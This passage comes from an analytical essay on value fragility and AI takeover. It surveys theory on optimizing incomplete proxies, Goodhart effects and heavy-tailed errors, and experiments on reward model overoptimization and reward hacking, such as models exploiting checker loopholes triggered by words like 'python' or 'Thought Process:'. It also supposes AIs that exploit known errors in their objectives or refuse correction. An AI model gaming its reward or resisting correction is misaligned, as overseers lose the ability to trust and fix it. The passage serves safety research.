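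Someone who finds all three unattractive can conclude that the general claim about slight differences is false. They could still accept the weaker claim that certain kinds of difference are ruinous, as well as Yudkowsky's argument about consciousness.

### Where reflection leads

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates two easily confused claims. The first is that if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one of them optimizes intensely will be worth little to the other. The second is that agents with slightly different psychologies (their present desires and convictions) will end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Both must be true for slight differences between two people's present desires to give each reason to expect little value from the other's ideal future.

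Suppose two people's values differ by 5%, by some agreed measure. If each round of reflection halves the difference, it is less than 0.2% after five rounds. If each round increases it by half, it reaches 38%. Reflection could therefore lead two people with almost the same psychology to quite different values, or bring two people who now disagree about a great deal to almost the same ones.

Carlsmith's best guess is that the second claim is false, because small variations on a single person would often arrive at the same values. He also knows of exceptions to the first. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with the future of an agent that wants as many as possible, but not the reverse. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be content with almost any universe that contained little of it, even one full of rocks. Carlsmith would not be surprised if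 the futures that various people would create after reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He admits that he imagines these futures only hazily, and he would like to see more rigorous work on when fragility holds.

Some writers on AI safety hope that there is a broad basin around good values, so that an AI only has to start near them. This could mean that reflection moves nearby values closer to good ones, or that nearby values lead to good futures even if they never change. The first would help only if the AI reflects before it does anything irreversible.

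If good values are as narrow a target as the fragility argument implies, building many AIs, or AIs with complicated values, would hardly help. Carlsmith points out that human values are complicated, but so are an enormous number of other possible values. And if each AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on the target, a thousand independent attempts would raise the chance that at least one would to only about one in a million.

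Yudkowsky is pessimistic about the first kind of basin because he thinks experience can correct an AI's beliefs but not its values. An AI that believes a weak bridge is strong can learn from its mistake when the bridge collapses, but no such event would show an AI that it is wrong not to value variety. Reflection could make its values more consistent without bringing them any closer to ours. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, adds that the first artificial minds will probably be tangles of conflicting drives, and that the values they end up with will depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds also fit this description.

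How reflection affects an error in an AI's values depends partly on the standards the AI uses to revise them. Suppose an AI doesn't mind repetition but wants to have values that people would endorse after careful thought. If it learns that people would object to repeating the same afternoon over and over, it has a reason to change its plan. An AI that cares only about the goods it already values has no such reason. The two AIs might behave identically in every test that involves only familiar human lives.

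## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimized

An AI that never revises its values will pursue the same objective for as long as it has resources. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically, usually with a machine whose designer gave it an objective, to find out how much of what the designer wanted would be preserved. They call such an objective a proxy because it stands in for something harder to specify.

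### Four goods and one budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L numbers, or attributes, each of which measures something people care about. People's utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also increases with every attribute restricts which combinations are possible. Each attribute has a lower bound, *b*.

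The proxy includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot, which can be any AI, aims only to increase the proxy. It changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

According to their first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention ends at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, at no loss to its objective, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. This would increase the proxy, so the final state wasn't the best one by the robot's objective.

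The proof assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others. But real goods often help produce one another. An AI that valued knowledge but not freedom might leave its scientists free because free scientists discover more, and freedom would then stay well above its minimum.

The first theorem does not establish how much utility is lost when an AI neglects a good. Suppose happiness, friendship, knowledge and variety share 4 units of resources, and the best division gives 1 unit to each. An AI that is right about the first three but omits variety leaves variety at its floor, say 0.01, and gives the others 1.33 each. The loss depends on how utility grows with each good. The table shows the total utility for three possible shapes of the utility function.

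| Amount of variety | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing omitted) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.56 | −3.75 |
| 0.0001 | 4.00 | 3.47 | −8.35 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.00 | 3.46 | falls without limit |

With a plain sum, nothing is lost because the other goods make up for variety completely. With square roots, which correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 2, about 89% of the best utility remains at a floor of 0.01, and nearly 87% remains even with no variety at all. With logarithms, which correspond to an elasticity of 1, each further drop in the floor does more damage than the last. The AI neglects variety equally in all three columns, so whether the neglect is ruinous depends on how well other goods can substitute for variety in human values.

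### When is neglect ruinous?

The exact condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is that, with the floors set aside, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

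If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level *u* or lower, provided that the floor of an attribute the proxy leaves out is below some level *B*. The value of *B* depends on *u*, the proxy and the attribute. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too, because the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy along a path where utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

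The first half of the proof resembles that of the first theorem. A continuous function on a compact set has a highest value, so among all the states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state, lower that attribute, and raise a mentioned one. The new state scores higher on the proxy than any state worth at least *u*, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy must end up in a state worth less than *u*.

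How low the floor must be depends on *u*, so the theorem does not imply unlimited losses when the floors are fixed. The theorem assumes a utility defined for all numbers, including negative ones, but its reasoning carries over to the example. With logarithms, each *u* has a low enough floor that is still above zero, but with square roots, utility never falls below 3.46 because variety cannot be negative.

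Optimizing an incomplete objective can be unsafe even when total value is a sum of separate goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if utility and cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, the cost of an extra unit stays above some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of resources never increases as an attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero. Most people would expect friendship or music to have diminishing returns of this kind. The severity of the harm then depends on how bad things are when an attribute is at its low end.

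Converting a utility of −3.75 into a fraction of the best feasible future's value requires assigning a utility to extinction. If extinction is as good as a world with 0.1 units of each good, its logarithmic utility is −9.21, and the future without variety is worth 0.59 on the lottery scale. If extinction is as good as a world with 0.5 units of each, the same future is worth −0.35. In both cases, a low enough floor on variety makes the future arbitrarily worse than extinction. That is hard to believe about variety, because a boring universe doesn't seem much worse than an empty one. It is easier to believe about freedom from agony, because agony can be extremely bad.

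Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure losses relative to the starting state. In their example, a company recommends content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.07 each while the other two fall to their minimum, which we take to be zero. The total drops to 14.1, which is worse than the starting state but still 71% of the best possible utility. A loss in this sense can be much smaller than the near-total loss that people who believe value is fragile have in mind.

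### Correction and a little care

In the basic model nobody can change the proxy, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider versions in which people can replace it at regular intervals. If the robot can move in any way, the best outcome people can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off immediately. Otherwise it might destroy a vast amount of something the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before anyone reacts.

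The result is much better if the robot also keeps constant any attributes its proxy leaves out. People can then give it a series of proxies, each including only the attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good. Under the paper's assumptions, this leads to the best possible state.

With the logarithmic version of the four goods, three corrections are enough to balance the goods. Suppose the AI has left variety at 0.01 and the other goods at 1.33. The first correction is to split resources evenly between variety and knowledge, which brings both to 0.67 and raises utility from −3.75 to −0.23. The second does the same for variety and happiness, and the third for knowledge and friendship, which leaves all four goods at 1. These corrections work only if the damage is reversible, someone can still tell which good is scarce, and the AI accepts new instructions, which it probably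 would not do if it had already determined the whole future.

Another assumption of the model is that the AI gives the omitted attribute no weight. If its objective were instead a sum of logarithms that gave variety a tenth of the weight of each other good, it would spend 0.13 units on variety, and the true utility would be −1.28 even if the floor were a billionth. A small weight on variety prevents unlimited loss in this example because the AI's objective then also places a very high value on the last traces of variety.

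### Every value present but combined wrongly

An AI whose objective includes every good can do worse than one whose objective leaves a good out. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the four goods, with happiness weighted 1% more than the others. It will put everything it can into happiness and leave the other three at 0.01. If true utility is a sum of logarithms, the result is −12.4, compared with −3.75 for the AI that omitted variety but balanced the other three goods. If true utility is a sum of square roots, the AI that included every good achieves 57% of the best possible utility.

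The philosopher Sven Neth made a related criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in 2026. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), he found the result insightful but argued that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues identify a condition under which such proxies can be catastrophic, meaning that expected human value approaches its lowest possible level as optimization becomes stronger, whatever the optimization method and starting probabilities.

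They illustrate a simpler case with a railway junction where an agent sets two switches for two trains. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train, and turning both at 0 because the trains crash. The agent values the crash at 1 but agrees with people about the other three settings. It would pass any test that allowed disagreement about a quarter of the settings, and would then crash the trains because it values that outcome most.

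In general, if people consider no state perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic by being wrong about a single state. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so the agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst. If people instead give some states the highest possible score and value the rest at two or more different levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other. For example, if a tenth of the settings were perfect, an agent that was wrong about fewer than a tenth could not be catastrophic. People who think many futures are about as good as possible therefore have less to fear from rare errors.

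These results show that a catastrophic proxy could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. If a single error gave a random railway setting the highest score, the agent would choose a setting of average quality, which might be fine. Learning systems also tend to make the same error across many similar cases, which is easier to notice than a mistake about one setting in a million. However, Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies remain possible in a continuous world no matter how rarely the test allows a disagreement beyond a given tolerance; only a limit on the AI's largest error would rule them out.

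### Why correlated measures come apart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. The most relevant to distorted values is extremal Goodhart, in which the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values.

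Among humans, a utilitarian and a Christian can both work to reduce poverty but want very different futures. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares such moral systems to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then head in opposite directions.

In Carlsmith's version of the argument for fragility, a powerful AI searches a much larger range of possible futures than the one where its values and ours were correlated. If the correlation vanishes outside that original range, the AI ranking a future highly is no evidence that the future is good by our values. We should then expect the future it ranks highest to be about as good as a random one, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Carlsmith notes that the argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the correlation breaks down.

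*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how this can happen. A language model gives one of three answers, the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, with the third scoring highest because it has a superficial feature that the proxy rewards. When the answers are weighted by how often the model gives them, quality and proxy score have a correlation of about 0.88, so the proxy looks excellent.

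Suppose someone now draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. The best-scoring of four averages 0.84, because this method usually selects the first answer over the second. The best-scoring of two hundred averages only 0.41, because the third answer is almost always among them and scores highest. Both changes in quality come from selecting for the same proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in learned proxies: strong optimization favours outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

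The rare cases need not be bad. If the third answer's quality had been 0.95, selecting from two hundred answers would have worked very well. Extremal Goodhart is therefore a reason to distrust a proxy in unfamiliar cases, but predicting the size of the loss requires knowing something about the proxy's errors in those cases.

### Heavy tails and light tails

One approach is to treat the measured score as the true value plus a random error and then look only at options with very high scores. The result depends mainly on how common huge errors are. If two strangers' heights add up to an extraordinary total, both are probably very tall, but if their fortunes do, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has ordinary wealth. Height is light-tailed, while wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding some amount shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the amount grows.

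If true value is light-tailed like height and the error is heavy-tailed like wealth, an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for errors that are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it returns to the average of all options. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options instead rises without limit.

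If true values and errors are both normally distributed, and errors have half the spread of true values, then on average 80% of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is real, however high the score is. Other distributions fall in between, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Suppose true value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, selecting for higher scores raises the expected true value to about 0.90, where it levels off. If the error follows a power law, as city sizes do, the expected true value rises at first but eventually falls back to 0.5.

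El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can be before selection causes this kind of harm. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than about the top half of the options may already be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An AI choosing one future from all those it could create is far more selective than that. But the rule applies to heavy-tailed errors, and strong selection does no harm when errors are normally distributed.

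Heavy tails in the true value have the opposite effect. When both value and error follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extremes if value has the heavier tail. If the value of different uses of resources is fat-tailed, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, an AI with independent, light-tailed errors would have a very good chance of finding the best uses, because their value would be far larger than the errors. It is unclear whether an AI's errors would be that small for strange and intense forms of wellbeing.

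Keeping an AI close to familiar behaviour doesn't necessarily help if errors in its reward are heavy-tailed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model that has learned from people's judgements. They usually add a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the reward model scores some answer a million points too high. Giving that answer once in a hundred thousand times adds 10 points to the average reward while hardly changing the model's overall behaviour. If errors were light-tailed, the original model would have been so unlikely to give such an answer that the penalty for making it even this common would outweigh the gain.

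They also looked at reward scores from two small open models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. The models are now old, and scores can have light tails over ordinary texts even if a more thorough search would find a text with an extreme score. The results also provide little evidence about errors in an AI's own view of entire futures.

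### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value, which is unlikely for an AI's values. For example, an AI might judge familiar lives accurately and go wrong mainly about bizarre ones. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which, without this assumption, even light-tailed errors lead to a poor result. Errors are normally distributed but occur only when the true value is between −1 and 1, and options outside that range are scored accurately. Because the errors have a larger spread than the true values, nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors, and the average true value never exceeds 1.

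*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible results of optimizing a measure into four cases. There is no Goodhart effect if the measure stays informative about the goal among the top scorers and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

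The benign case arises when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. The correlation between the measure and the goal fades among the top scores because those scores are so close together that they explain little of the remaining variation in the goal. Their formula also implies that, under joint normality, optimizing any measure that starts out positively correlated with the goal will keep raising the goal on average, so a fading correlation is poor evidence that optimization has become harmful.

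In the strong case, the goal value averages 1 before selection, and large errors occur mostly where the goal value is low. Under one choice of settings, requiring a score ten times the minimum error lowers the average to roughly 0.01. If the error has a lighter tail, the average drops to about 0.001. This reverses the usual rule that lighter tails are safer, because here a large error is even stronger evidence of a low goal value when the error's tail is light.

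When the error depends on the goal, optimization can lead to outcomes that are worse than mediocre. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is most negative. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal then falls without limit. Their theorem shows only that this is possible. For an AI's values, the corresponding worry would be that the AI overrates terrible futures the most, and nothing in the mathematics makes that likely.

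They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system has only one wrong number, which gives the user's original tastes ten times too much weight, so the measure underestimates this shift. It has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best version scores 56,539 on the true goal, but the version with the highest measured score gets only 986, less than 2% as much. The authors caution that such a simple simulation does not prove that the same thing happens in practice.

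### How much would an AI have to be told?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. In their comparison, a robot that moves its joints at random falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

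To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. *D* measures how far the threshold exceeds the result of maximizing a random objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *p* is a capable agent's chance of success if it tries to bring about the single most achievable outcome. When *p* is tiny, the designer has to specify a huge number of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

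Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximizing a random objective yields about 0.001, and *p* is one in a billion. Then *D* is about 4, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is much less than the text developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a proxy for an agent that maintains a company's software could need far more data, because specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and a safe proxy would need millions or billions of outcomes.

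Their bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and argue that the number could still be enormous. But the clusters are still independent, so an agent that learned that agony is bad in one cluster would have to learn it again in the next. People, by contrast, evaluate unfamiliar futures by applying general ideas about suffering, freedom and friendship, and an AI that had learned those ideas correctly would need far less information than the bound suggests.

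## What trained AI systems show about missing and distorted goals

Developers already train language models to score highly on learned reward models, so researchers can measure how the quality people actually want changes as the score rises. People can't judge millions of answers, so most researchers use a larger or more capable model instead of human judges and call its score the gold score. The reward model used in training is called the proxy.

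### The rise and fall of the gold score

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They optimized a language model's answers against each proxy with best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

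With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

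Here α mostly determines how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The table shows the gain that the formulas imply, as a share of its highest value.

| Distance, relative to the peak | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
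| 3 | −300% | −30% |

Zero in this table represents the original model's average answer, so a model that has lost its whole gain does no better or worse than the original. If best-of-*n* peaked at *n* = 32, the search would have to grow to about *n* = 60,000 before the gain disappeared.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The last row of the table is less trustworthy because the formulas fall without limit, whereas best-of-*n* can never return anything worse than the worst answer the original model would have given.

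Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then reward length far beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy's errors had been independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. The researchers compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are not much evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

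The same curve appeared in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a rough gold score, though a simple quadratic fitted about as well.

### Slow declines and steep ones

Developers now often replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately on medical and scientific rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on new questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer scored the answers. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240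 and fell to about 28% by step 600, a loss of about a tenth, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, with the same training method, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%, a loss of almost a third.

One cause of such gaps is a judge that gives credit for information the answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained the same model on health questions and found that the training reward rose while a panel of judges gave lower and lower scores. The training judge gave high marks on some criteria even though the answer contained none of the information they asked for.

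A judge model's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it will work when another model is trained on its judgments. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared a judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better of two short stories with one that just chose. The reasoning judge agreed more often with the gold model, the standard of comparison, on stories written by people. But when each judge was used to train a story-writing model, the simple judge usually produced the better writer. In the main comparison, the simple judge's writer peaked at 961 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise contests), while the reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the 501-point version would win about 15% of contests against the 803-point version.

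The two judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model's reliability is uncertain too. It matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but nobody checked whether it still matched readers' judgments of the strange stories that appear late in training.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters is a proxy's accuracy among the best answers, not its accuracy overall. This affects what counts as a small error in an AI's values.

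### When the score collapses

In mathematics and programming, a model's answer is usually right or wrong, so researchers can measure the true score directly and deliberately add errors to the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Some models can learn well even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the questions. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. A different model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions.

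Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a correct checker solved 86% of the problems. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6%. With a similar loophole for answers that began with "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64%. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much more reward the trick brought than honest attempts did, and on how often the untrained model used it.

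The true score can therefore level off, decline slowly or collapse, and the proxy's error rate alone doesn't determine which will happen. In these experiments, a trick does no harm if the model never happens to find it. This is reassuring about rare errors in present systems, but much less so about an AI that could work out where its objective was wrong and would have a reason to exploit those errors.

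### More data and fresh feedback

Training a proxy on more comparisons improves it, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The result covers only the best stopping point, so it doesn't show how much worse the gold score gets if optimization continues past it.

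Asking for new judgements during training works better in theory. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the proxy *k* times during the run should raise the gold score by an extra βd log *k*. At the distance d where a single run's gold score peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the single run's gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models. In each round they collected the gold model's preferences between the latest answers, retrained the proxy and optimized again. Over-optimization decreased, especially when they kept data from all earlier rounds. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Some models also failed to recover from early over-optimization if training continued from the damaged version instead of restarting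 from the original. Researchers can always return to a saved copy of a model, but nobody could return a galaxy to its state before it was settled.

### Leaving something off the list

Most of these failures are distortions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes them from omissions in the rubric. It found that stronger judges greatly reduced the distortions without eliminating them, but didn't make up for the omissions. When the rubric left out important ways an answer can be bad, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges giving an overall opinion without it preferred the original.

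So in those judges' opinion, the qualities missing from the rubric worsened more than the listed ones improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of neglect, but a preference for the original model shows only the direction of the change, not its size.

An incomplete list of criteria does less damage if the missing criteria change during training. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The model's final score on scientific questions was near 53%, compared with 46% when it trained on the full list. On medical questions, removing 60% was slightly worse than removing none. Random removal probably helped because a shortcut for satisfying one criterion was no longer rewarded every time, while every criterion still counted on average. An AI that permanently lacks a value does not get this benefit.

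### Losing variety

The model in the rubric experiments stopped varying its answers without being told to. Late in training, its answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question ran to the length limit. These templates met the criteria about structure but added little content. The models trained with changing rubrics kept more variety in their word choices.

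Finished commercial models may have a similar problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

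In their best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found no second group of that kind. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, weavers in 13.6%, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Metaphors about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

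Their more serious objection is to the comparison with randomly paired answers. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Nobody has measured how similar 50 people's answers would be, and the critics leave open whether models are unusually repetitive.

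The analogy with boredom is loose, because each of the 50 answers came from a fresh start and the model could not know that it had already written about a river. A person with no memory of earlier requests might also give the same metaphor every time. A closer test would let a model see everything it had written so far and check whether it moved on to other ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models can produce other ideas but seldom do so by default. In that respect, they are more like an AI that understands variety but gives it little weight than one that has no concept of it.

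### Searching for the highest-scoring input

A more direct way to examine a learned concept is to look for the inputs that activate it most strongly. A language model that judges answers has a concept of a correct answer, and the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found that very odd inputs can satisfy it. Some judges approved an answer consisting only of a colon. Single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" led one large open model to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, but one of OpenAI's reasoning models only 6% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

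That output was about as good as an answer could be by the judge's standard. But this weakness varies widely between judges. One type, which outputs a score directly instead of writing a verdict, was robust to simple tricks that fooled the other type up to 78% of the time.

Image classifiers show a similar contrast. A researcher can start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise a classifier's score for "dog". With an ordinary classifier, the result often looks like coloured static, even though the classifier rates it as almost certainly a dog. In adversarial training, developers make small changes to each photograph that are designed to cause a wrong label, and train the classifier to give the right one anyway. With a classifier trained this way, the same search tends to produce recognizable fur, eyes and muzzles.

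Two classifiers can learn from the same photographs and both do well on ordinary pictures, while only one responds to features that people would also call dog-like. Training can therefore bring a machine's concept closer to the human one in cases the original examples didn't cover. This is evidence against the idea that any concept a machine learns from examples must be fundamentally different from the human one.

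Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, and stronger attacks have defeated many defences that looked secure when they were new. An image can also be recognizable but wrong, such as a dog with three muzzles and no body. Similarly, a future shaped by distorted values might contain obvious happiness and friendship, arranged in a way that people would find horrible. That would be a much smaller error than producing the equivalent of static, but the loss could still be large.

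### From a score to the worth of a future

The measured declines don't measure how much value an imperfect AI would preserve, because the share that remains depends on what counts as zero. The scientific answers that fell from 67.5% to 46% kept 68% of their best score if zero means an answer that meets no criteria. If zero instead means the untrained model's score, and that score had been 40% (an invented figure), only 22% of the improvement would have remained. On the scale for futures, zero means extinction, which neither of these zeros represents.

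The gold scores also leave out some of what matters. A model that predicts people's preferences can be wrong about them, and people can prefer answers that only appear to be good. If the gold judge and the proxy make the same mistake, their curves will not separate, and the result will look like a success.

The experiments also don't show whether the values of different goods add or multiply. Adding up a judge's points for accuracy, clarity and completeness assumes that they add, so the total can't test that assumption. The experiments provide evidence about how far an optimized system will drift from a goal its training describes badly, but not about how much value would be lost as a result.

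## Does the loss come from maximization rather than from imperfect goals?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training against an imperfect proxy made a language model's answers better before it made them worse. A developer who stopped at the peak would have kept the whole gain. This suggests that value fragility may be a problem with maximizers, and that imperfect goals may do little harm in an agent that doesn't push them to extremes. If so, an AI without boredom would be fairly safe as long as it never searched for the single best afternoon.

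### How much optimization does the argument need?

In his 2024 essay on value fragility and takeover, Carlsmith asks whether real AIs would optimize as intensely as the argument for fragility requires. The usual answer is that intensity comes with power, because a superintelligence that wants anything at all will find the future that best satisfies what it wants. Carlsmith suspects that desires can also differ in some way unrelated to the agent's power. He doubts that nearly every sophisticated agent must maximize a utility function, or that its values must be only about outcomes. A person who refuses to lie, for example, cares about her own actions as well as their results.

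The familiar paperclip maximizer example also assumes that the AI always wants more paperclips, cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow, and wants only one kind of thing. A different AI might get 99% of its possible utility from a tiny amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It might count a misleading answer as honest if every sentence in it is true. On most questions about tax returns or bicycle repairs, it would answer as an honest AI would. Carlsmith finds it unclear how much optimization, and in which situations, would make the two AIs behave radically differently.

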